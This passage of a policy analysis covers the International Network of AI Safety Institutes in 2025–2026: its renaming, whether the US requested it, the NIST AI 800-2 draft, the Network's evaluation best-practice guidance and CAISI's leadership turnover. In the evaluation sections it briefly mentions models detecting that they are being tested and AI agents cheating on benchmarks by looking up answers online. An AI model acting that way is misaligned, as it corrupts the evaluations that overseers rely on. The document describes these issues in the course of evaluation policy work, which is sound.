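UK government officials said the change reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Kim similarly told Yoo that the members needed to realign their priorities after a year of rapid change (*Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says*, 2025).

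Part of this is convincing. All three joint tests had been mainly about method, and in Paris the directors had agreed to focus on technical matters. "Measurement" and "evaluation" describe that work better than "safety" does. The old name also no longer described the members well. Of the three institutes that ran the first joint test, only Singapore's still called itself a safety institute, and the EU AI Office never had.

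The pace of AI is a weaker reason for the new name. Faster progress makes good measurement more urgent, but it makes safety more urgent too, and neither Kim nor the British officials explained why it should require dropping the word "safety". In October Kim had said the institutes were moving from hypothetical threats towards malicious use of AI. If that was the new priority, "security" would have been the obvious choice, as it had been in London, but the members preferred words that no government was likely to dislike.

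#### Whether the United States asked for it

Only Rachovitsa provides direct evidence of an American request. In November 2025, before the members adopted the new name, she wrote that the United States and Britain had suggested renaming the Network and that the others had refused. Yoo's July report describes the proposal as "following the UK and US rebranding", which could mean that the two governments made it or only that their example inspired it. In December Yoo wrote of "UK-led calls" for the change, which suggests that Britain led the effort but does not rule out American support.

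Rachovitsa's account of the joint proposal is slightly uncertain. In the same passage she writes that the United States took no part in the second joint test, whereas the Network's own report credits it with input and analysis. She had also set out to criticise both governments for abandoning safety, so a joint proposal suited her argument. However, the proposal would have been consistent with other American actions. She reports that NIST had instructed scientists who work with the American institute to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. The US government would presumably have been glad to see "AI safety" dropped elsewhere too.

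No official document from any member shows that the United States asked for the name change. CAISI used the new name in February 2026 without mentioning the old one. It claimed to have founded the Network and shaped the consensus, but did not list the name change among its achievements.

#### Keeping Washington in

The members may also have changed the name to suit the Trump administration without being asked. Kraus wrote in August 2025 that the word "safety" had become a liability in Washington because some Republicans regarded "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. In April, Senator Ted Cruz had accused a non-profit group of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" of that kind. Kraus expected the administration to distrust any international discussion of AI risk, even if only a small part of it touched on race, gender or misinformation. Foreign governments also had tariffs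 and military aid to worry about, and might avoid quarrels over AI for those reasons alone.

The new name fits this explanation well. The Action Plan's domestic tasks include support for "the science of measuring and evaluating AI models", and the Network's new name refers to science, measurement and evaluation. An American official could therefore attend its meetings as part of the president's plan. The name also follows Haven's 2024 advice to present the Network as a place to exchange testing methods. American involvement became more visible at about this time. After staying out of the July test and the research agenda, the United States hosted the San Diego meeting and then publicised its results.

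The timing fits this view poorly. The United States stayed in the Network after the members refused the new name in July, and by October they were planning to meet in San Diego. American participation did not depend on the change, at least not openly. No member has said that it agreed to the name for Washington's sake, but members would probably not say so even if they had.

American pressure is also easy to overstate. Kraus considered Trump's influence the main cause of a general retreat from safety among democracies, but he showed that some of the retreat began earlier. In late 2023, a year before Trump's election, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. Kraus connected this with the rise of Mistral, a French AI company whose co-founder Cédric O, a former minister, had warned that compliance costs could put it out of business. The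 G7 leaders' statement on AI in June 2025 did not contain the word "safety". Several of the Network's members therefore had their own reasons to prefer more optimistic language.

The evidence best supports the view that Britain initiated the name change. Britain had renamed its own institute, was about to take over the Network, and, according to Yoo, led the calls for the change. British officials probably knew the Americans would welcome it, and it is quite possible that the Americans had supported it since July. But the US change of policy could have affected the decision even if the United States made no demand.

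### How much the name matters

Rachovitsa makes the best argument for taking the loss of "safety" seriously. She defines security as protecting AI systems from malicious actors, while safety covers all harm to individuals and society, intended or not. Lutnick had told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". If no institute studies a risk, nobody will demonstrate it, and officials can keep treating it as speculation.

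A security institute may not study chatbots that make lonely teenagers dependent on them, for example, because nobody has attacked the system. Without research there is little evidence of harm, and that lack of evidence becomes a reason not to fund the research. A name can have this effect even if it isn't binding, because it influences which projects staff propose and which ones ministers expect. The British institute's new name came with a narrower agenda.

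The Network also changed how it described its purpose. In their mission statement, the members called themselves technical organisations "that aim to advance AI safety", and their first priority was research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The December press release gives the purpose as measuring and evaluating "the capabilities of advanced AI". The word "risk" does not appear in it, and "safety" appears only in the old name. After San Diego, the members also listed as an open question whether an evaluation needs a theory of how the thing it measures could cause harm, although a safety institute would presumably say that it does.

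Very little about the Network changed in December except its name and leadership. It kept the same ten members and gained no new power to require anything. British officials did not withdraw the mission statement or announce that members would stop testing for any particular danger. Each institute still took its instructions from its own government, so Japanese or Korean officials could still study unintended harm under the new name.

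Measurement is also a large part of safety. Whatever they call their network, governments cannot agree on whether a model is dangerous if their scores for it differ as widely as they did in the November 2024 pilot. A neutral name might even help if it lets American scientists work on shared methods without defending the word "safety" to their superiors. Kraus acknowledged that one could see the British renaming as largely cosmetic, but then pointed to the dropped work on bias.

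That example suggests judging a renaming by what work is dropped with it. The new name describes only testing, one of the Network's three original topics, and British officials did not mention the other two, risk assessment and synthetic content, in December. The members have not announced an end to work on either, but the British coordinator's stated task for 2026 was to write guidance on evaluations.

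## The Network's work on evaluation practice and the US position in 2026

As their first step towards that guidance, the members published a list on 13 February 2026, about ten weeks after the San Diego meeting. It set out eight points about evaluating AI on which they agreed and five questions on which they did not. A longer best practice document followed in July. CAISI contributed to both, in a year when it went through two directors and lost influence in Washington.

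### The eight points of agreement

Four of the eight points that the AI Security Institute published for the Network concern test design. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they write or run it. They should choose prompts and settings that suit that purpose, design the test so that its results hold in ordinary use, and consider how a model performs in other languages and cultures. A fifth point is that even a team with little money should check its results for serious faults, for instance by reading transcripts. The other three concern reports, which should give enough detail about the method for readers to repeat the test, describe each evaluation separately, and make the main findings clear to readers without specialist training.

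Few people would dispute the advice to set clear objectives and write readable reports. The advice on prompts and settings matters most, because those choices can change a score by a wide margin, as they did in the November 2024 pilot. For example, a tax office that wants a model to answer letters from the public can test it with a plain prompt and one attempt at each letter. A cyber defence agency that wants to know whether the same model could help criminals break into tax records should adjust its prompts and settings and give the model many attempts at each task.

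A model might complete 15 of 100 break-in tasks with a plain prompt and 40 after testers work to draw out its abilities. Both figures are correct, but a minister who saw only the first would badly underestimate the danger. The members now agreed that a report should describe the testers' efforts, but had not settled how much effort is enough.

### Risk models and the other open questions

That disagreement is part of one of the five open questions, what evaluators should prioritise when money, people and time are short. The members also left open how much information evaluators should share, how flexible a standard report template should be, and how to test a whole AI system, such as a customer service application, rather than the model inside it.

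The remaining question was whether evaluations should use "risk models". A risk model is a theory of how the ability a test measures could lead to real-world harm. Suppose an AI model can find the mistake in 80 of 100 descriptions of failed laboratory experiments. That score alone does not show that the AI model is dangerous. Under one possible risk model, amateurs who try to grow a dangerous virus usually give up when an experiment fails and they can't tell why. If trained virologists find only 40 of the 100 mistakes, the AI model might remove the main obstacle. A critic could dispute a particular step, for example by showing that most amateurs fail earlier because nobody will sell them the materials.

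Some participants in San Diego objected that evaluations do not always measure risk. This is true of many public benchmarks, such as tests of how well a model reads Korean. But risk assessment had been one of the Network's three founding topics, and in November 2024 the members had agreed on six criteria for it. The February list clearly includes two of them, transparency and reproducibility. It also includes the goal of writing reports that policymakers can understand, which is a weaker version of the 2024 criterion that assessments be actionable. It does not include the earlier advice to consult outsiders or to repeat an assessment as a model changes.

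In 2024 the members started from a possible harm and considered how to assess it, whereas in 2026 they started from a test and could not agree on whether harm had to be considered. The comparison is slightly unfair, because advice on running a test covers less ground than advice on judging a risk, and the members have not withdrawn the 2024 criteria. The AI Security Institute did not identify who objected. Companies as well as governments took part in the 2026 discussions, so the objection did not necessarily come from CAISI or any other member.

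The members continued to pay attention to languages after the Network changed its name. They repeated the main lesson of their 2025 tests, that a model's safeguards may work differently depending on where and how people use it. The United States had not taken part in the language tests but accepted the conclusion.

### CAISI's statement of 13 February

CAISI published its own short statement on the same day. In it, CAISI claimed to have founded the Network and repeated the Action Plan's aims of promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence, but described none of the eight points. CAISI used most of the statement to explain to American readers why a US agency belongs to such a group.

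CAISI justified its membership by citing the Action Plan and Lutnick's instructions of June 2025. From those instructions, it mentioned the duties to develop guidelines and to help industry with voluntary standards. It left out the duty to guard against burdensome foreign regulation, which would have alarmed the Europeans most, so its statement was milder than its mandate allowed.

Little in the eight points seems especially American or likely to trouble an authoritarian government. A laboratory in Beijing could read its transcripts and report its margins of error without changing its politics. CAISI may have meant that if democracies agree on common methods first, other countries will have to follow them. It may also have borrowed the Action Plan's language because an agency that works with foreign governments needs to show the White House that it is following orders. These explanations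 are guesses, and both could be true.

CAISI ended its post about the list by promising to advocate "for U.S. interests" and for international methods that reflect good measurement science. The other members could easily support the second aim. The British post about the list does not mention any country's values or interests.

The dates make it difficult to judge CAISI's claim that its work, including a draft on automated tests, had shaped the consensus. The members met in early December, CAISI released the draft on 30 January, and the list came out two weeks later. American staff may well have presented the ideas in San Diego before publishing them, but they may also have picked up some from their colleagues there. At the time of the draft's release, CAISI attributed its contents to work with leading American AI organisations and to research at NIST and elsewhere, without mentioning the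 Network. The July document is much better evidence of American influence, because the members themselves acknowledged that influence.

### The American draft, NIST AI 800-2

The draft, numbered AI 800-2 in NIST's series, is titled *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. In an automated benchmark evaluation, a program or a second model marks the answers. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI chose this method because it is common and suits organisations short of time, expertise or money. CAISI conceded that such tests cannot serve every purpose and expected to write guidelines for other kinds later. It wrote the voluntary practices mainly for technical staff at companies that build or use AI and at outside testing organisations, and it invited comments until 31 March.

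Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the evaluation process in the draft. An evaluator first defines an objective and selects benchmarks that fit it. The evaluator then designs a protocol (the full set of procedures for the test), runs the test, tracks the results and looks for bugs. Finally, the evaluator analyses the statistics, shares details and data, and makes only claims that the results support.

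Four principles guide the protocol. Comparability means that a difference between two scores should reflect a difference between the models. External validity means that the test should resemble real use. Cost control limits spending on computing and staff. The fourth principle, performance optimisation, is CAISI's term for elicitation.

The Princeton researchers approved of this structure but thought the draft paid too much attention to accuracy. An AI agent that completes 70 per cent of its tasks might fail on the same 30 per cent every time, in which case its owner can avoid giving it those tasks, or it might fail on different tasks each day, so that nobody can plan for the failures. Its average score would be the same in both cases. In more than 500 benchmark runs on 14 leading models, the researchers found that accuracy had risen steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability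 had improved only a little. They wanted CAISI to make reliability a fifth principle, and in their own work they ran every task five times.

Civil rights groups raised a more basic objection, that the draft gave evaluators too little guidance on considering discrimination when they decide what to measure. *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations, describes the Alliance's attempt to apply the draft to a test of whether language models steer homebuyers towards different neighbourhoods according to race. The Alliance found that the most important decision was the first one, what to measure. An evaluator could follow the draft's practices carefully and never check whether a model treats two otherwise identical buyers differently. The groups wanted the guidance to include such checks for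 fields like housing, lending and employment.

### The Network's first best practice document

The members finished their own guidance in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. *Best Practice* (NAAIMES, 2026), published under the Network's new abbreviation, says it "builds on" existing guidance, "most notably" NIST AI 800-2. It is for third-party evaluators, who test other people's models for governments and businesses, and covers only automated tests with existing benchmarks. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2026) records a contribution from the Australian AI Safety Institute, which did not exist when Australia joined the Network.

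#### Choosing what to measure

An evaluator first states the reason for the test and then defines the "construct", the specific ability being tested, such as answering graduate-level science questions. The evaluator should also explain why a benchmark measures that ability and what it leaves out.

The members advise evaluators to avoid saturated benchmarks, on which the best models all score too high to be told apart. GSM8K, the school maths test from the 2024 pilot, was nearly saturated when Llama scored 96 per cent. Private questions reduce the risk of contamination, in which a model has seen the questions in its training data and may remember the answers.

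Scores are also less reliable when a test has few questions. On a 100-question test, a model that would get 70 per cent of all such questions right can easily score from 61 to 79 by chance. A five-point lead over another model would therefore be weak evidence that a model is better. The members recommend calculating in advance how many questions a comparison needs.

#### Making results comparable

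The discussion of comparability may be the most useful part for governments. The members distinguish between how a model produces its answers and how evaluators mark them. Evaluators should always use the same criteria and the same human or automatic markers for every model. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another.

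The new advice would have helped the institutes in November 2024, because an evaluator who follows it can tell a disagreement about method from a mistake. The Singaporean program misread maths answers, a marking fault that needed correcting. The gap in reading scores came from different prompts, so the institutes could have accepted it once they had explained what each score represented.

#### Drawing out a model's best performance

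The members call this step capability elicitation and give their most detailed advice on it. They advise evaluators to divide a benchmark into three parts with no overlap. Evaluators explore the model's behaviour on typically two to five questions, then tune their prompts and settings on 70 to 80 per cent of the questions. They report the score from the remaining 20 to 30 per cent, which they do not look at until they have finished tuning. With 200 questions, a team might explore with four, tune on 146 and report on 50.

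Without this division, a team can mistake chance for improvement. Suppose a model would answer 60 per cent of questions correctly whichever of 20 prompts the team uses. On 50 questions, chance typically moves a score by about seven points. If the team tries all 20 prompts on the same 50 questions and publishes the best result, it could report nearly 70 per cent even though the model is no better than before. The members call reusing the questions in this way "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation.

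The percentages are a rule of thumb, as the members acknowledge, and they work poorly for small benchmarks. If the British institute had applied them to the 40 hacking tasks it used in 2025, it would have had 8 to 12 left for the reported score. One lucky success would have changed that score by about ten percentage points.

#### Running the test and looking for faults

The members advise evaluators to start with small runs, keep complete logs, and record the model version, the company that served it and every setting. The same model can perform differently on two companies' servers, for instance because one has compressed it to save money, so the members suggest comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large discrepancy.

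Drawing on problems from their joint tests, they also advise evaluators to check an AI judge against human markers on a representative sample. They recommend looking for signs that a model has detected that it is being tested, and for cheating, such as looking up the answers online. Executive Gov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* reports that the American draft has a similar warning about internet access.

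The 2024 pilot's idea of registering a method in advance nearly disappeared. In 2026 the members called "preregistration" best practice in their glossary but did not include it in the steps for evaluators.

### How much of the American draft carried over

Side by side, the two texts have nearly the same order until the last stage.

| Subject | NIST AI 800-2 draft, January 2026 | Network document, July 2026 | Contributions from other members |
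|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Practice 1.1 | Section B.1 | Singaporean guidance; a reference to the EU's code of practice |
| Choice of benchmarks | Practice 1.2 | Section B.2 | British and Singaporean testing software |
| Protocol | Practice 2.1, with four principles | Section C.1, with three of the four | Singaporean guidance on repeated trials |
| Elicitation | The fourth principle, "performance optimization" | A long subsection of its own | British term and British three-way split |
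| Code, tracking and debugging | Practices 2.2 to 2.4 | Sections C.2 to C.4 | A British-American paper on reading logs |
| Analysis and reporting | Practices 3.1 to 3.3 | No section | None |

The structure clearly comes from American work. The members credit NIST for the three principles they kept, and they refer readers to its draft AI 800-2 ten times in the main text, more often than to any other work. Often they summarize a step and refer the reader to the draft for details. They also draw on CAISI's research on cheating by AI agents. No other member supplied material as extensive as the US contribution.

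But the members did more than reissue the draft. British staff led the drafting, and the section on elicitation, where a tester has the most to decide, follows a method the British institute had already published. The software the members recommend is Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. Their explanation of why a test needs an objective comes almost unchanged from the February list. They present the guidance as a way to build trust and help people adopt AI, without mentioning American values or authoritarian influence.

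In 2024 Allen and Adamson had hoped that American officials could use the Network to shape the EU's code of practice. The EU finished the code in July 2025, a year before the Network had any guidance to offer. The members then cited the code's requirements for valid and reproducible tests in a footnote to their own document, so on this point, at least, the EU's rules influenced the Network first.

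The omission of the last stage, interpreting results, matters more than the additions. The members declared that stage out of scope, although three of their eight points in February had concerned reporting. They kept some advice on reporting, such as giving margins of error, but put it in the section on debugging. Two institutes that follow the guidance might both find that a model answers 60 per cent of a set of questions about hacking, and would still have no common way of explaining the result to a minister. The members gave no reason for the omission, but they may have wanted to agree on report templates first.

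The members also excluded tests of AI agents, attempts to break through safeguards, and studies of whether people do better at a task with a model than without one. They noted that many of the practices also apply to agents, and pointed readers to AI 800-2 and other work for the rest. The exclusions are reasonable for a first document, but they cover most of what the institutes had originally wanted to know about dangerous models. The guidance would also have done little to reduce the gap between the Singaporean and Korean scores for office agents, which came from the software around the agents.

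Despite the agreement on languages, the members' July text mentions languages in its opening sentence but gives no advice on testing in more than one. It also omits the checks on discrimination that the civil rights groups requested. It includes slightly more of the Princeton researchers' input, recommending several trials for each question and citing their work on the reliability of agents.

### The meetings in India and Seoul

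The members had planned to meet at the AI Impact Summit in India in February to compare what they had learned, try their methods on practical cases and choose priorities. CAISI had announced that it would promote American interests there. Nobody appears to have published an account of what its officials did at the meeting or who represented the United States.

The Seoul meeting took place alongside that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. UK AISI reported that members showed one another their evaluation tools, discussed the difficulties of testing agents, and met people from industry and civil society. It listed the United States as a member and named AI 800-2 as the main basis for the new guidance, but did not describe anything that American officials said or did in Seoul. The best evidence of a US contribution is therefore AI 800-2 itself, which CAISI wrote in January.

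The institutes of Singapore, Canada and France published companion papers, each on one of the questions left open in February. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues that people use applications rather than bare models, so a test should reproduce the application and the setting in which people use it. The French institute recommended beginning with the decision that a test will inform. It advised evaluators with little money to run a quick test first and go further only if the result might change that decision.

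The Canadian institute argued for openness in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department, ISED. The institute wanted evaluators to explain their purpose and method clearly, but to withhold details that could help an attacker, such as the questions in a test on biological weapons or the tricks that got past a model's safeguards. The Canadian page also lists a post by the EU AI Office's safety unit that the British institute did not mention, so the series may have four parts.

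None of the papers came from CAISI. This is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because CAISI had already supplied the longest single contribution to the main document and had more pressing problems that month.

### CAISI's testing role in Washington

CAISI's position had seemed fairly strong in the spring. In May 2026 it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to those its predecessor had signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. The same month, NIST removed "safety" from the name of the consortium that advises on its AI work. The National reported that the consortium would focus on innovation and adoption, with six task groups on measurement and evaluation.

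On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. He gave the leading roles to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that NIST was only to be consulted. Its writers could not tell whether the arrangement would use CAISI's tests or run alongside them. One of them, Elham Tabassi, had been the institute's first chief technology officer, so she knew the work well but was not disinterested.

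Three days later Trump replaced Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024. Under Lutnick's instructions, CAISI was still the companies' main contact for testing, but other agencies now had a competing claim to the companies' attention.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had not published the document, the measures it would use or a starting date. Some secrecy is understandable in work that involves the National Security Agency, but it leaves the Network's other members unable to compare their methods with those the US government applies to its most advanced models. In February, CAISI and those members had agreed that evaluators should explain their methods and choices.

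### A year without a settled director

Collin Burns left the post of CAISI director after less than a week (24matins, 2026, *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va*). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and no public explanation followed. His departure left CAISI without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST (2026) had announced Raman's confirmation two weeks earlier. He had been an engineering dean at Purdue University and now had to learn about both NIST and CAISI.

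In early October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" in the White House. *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026) reported that the force would coordinate the government's dealings with AI. By the end of the month the US institute had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than any human, so the new name suggests a larger ambition than the old one. The institute's resources did not obviously grow to match. In March the Japanese institute had put the US institute's staff at about 60, and in November the Associated Press still called the US institute "tiny".

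Some domestic testing work continued. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark from the American company Scale AI that should help government agencies judge the risks of using models in chemistry. Its subject matches the chemical risk testing that Lutnick had assigned to the institute.

The Associated Press gave a bleaker picture on 8 November. PBS News' version of the story, *AP sources* (2026), says that officials at the institute had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), says that the institute still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

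The halt in publishing could affect the Network more than the vacancy at the top. The United States no longer had a formal leadership role, and its influence in 2026 rested largely on having a good draft ready when other members needed one. An institute that does not publish can still advise its partners in private, but they cannot cite the advice or build public guidance on it. The reporting line is a separate problem because, if the White House can influence the institute's findings, other governments have less reason to trust a test result that favours an American company or counts against a Chinese one. No member has publicly complained about either development.

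### American diplomacy outside the Network

The administration put more visible effort into other groups. In June the State Department held a summit in Washington for Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI technology and rare earths. Tanner and colleagues report that 34 other countries joined the United States in a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. The department then invited bids for projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. Even a $1 million project would be worth more than a quarter of what USAID had pledged in San Francisco in 2024. Pax Silica does not replace the Network, since it deals with supply chains rather than test methods, but the money gives some idea of the administration's priorities.

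The German Marshall Fund, a think tank that works on relations between the United States and Europe, sees US membership of the Network as one of several pieces of evidence that Washington has not abandoned AI safety altogether. Its analysis, *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, advises Europeans to use the Network for talks with American officials, and to speak of cybersecurity, catastrophic risk or children's safety rather than "AI safety". The advice on tone seems sound, but it is less clear how far such talks could go while the US institute has no permanent leader.

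### The Network at the end of 2026

CAISI's statement of 13 February appears to be the latest the US government has published specifically about the Network. There is no sign that the United States has left or announced a plan to leave, and the British institute still counted it among the same ten members in July. No later change in membership has become public.

Britain described itself as Network Coordinator "in 2026". By early December no government had announced who would coordinate the Network in 2027. The members intend to write their next guidance mainly about AI agents. AI 800-2 already covers agents, so they have an American text to start from. In July, however, they were still citing the draft, more than three months after CAISI had stopped taking comments on it.
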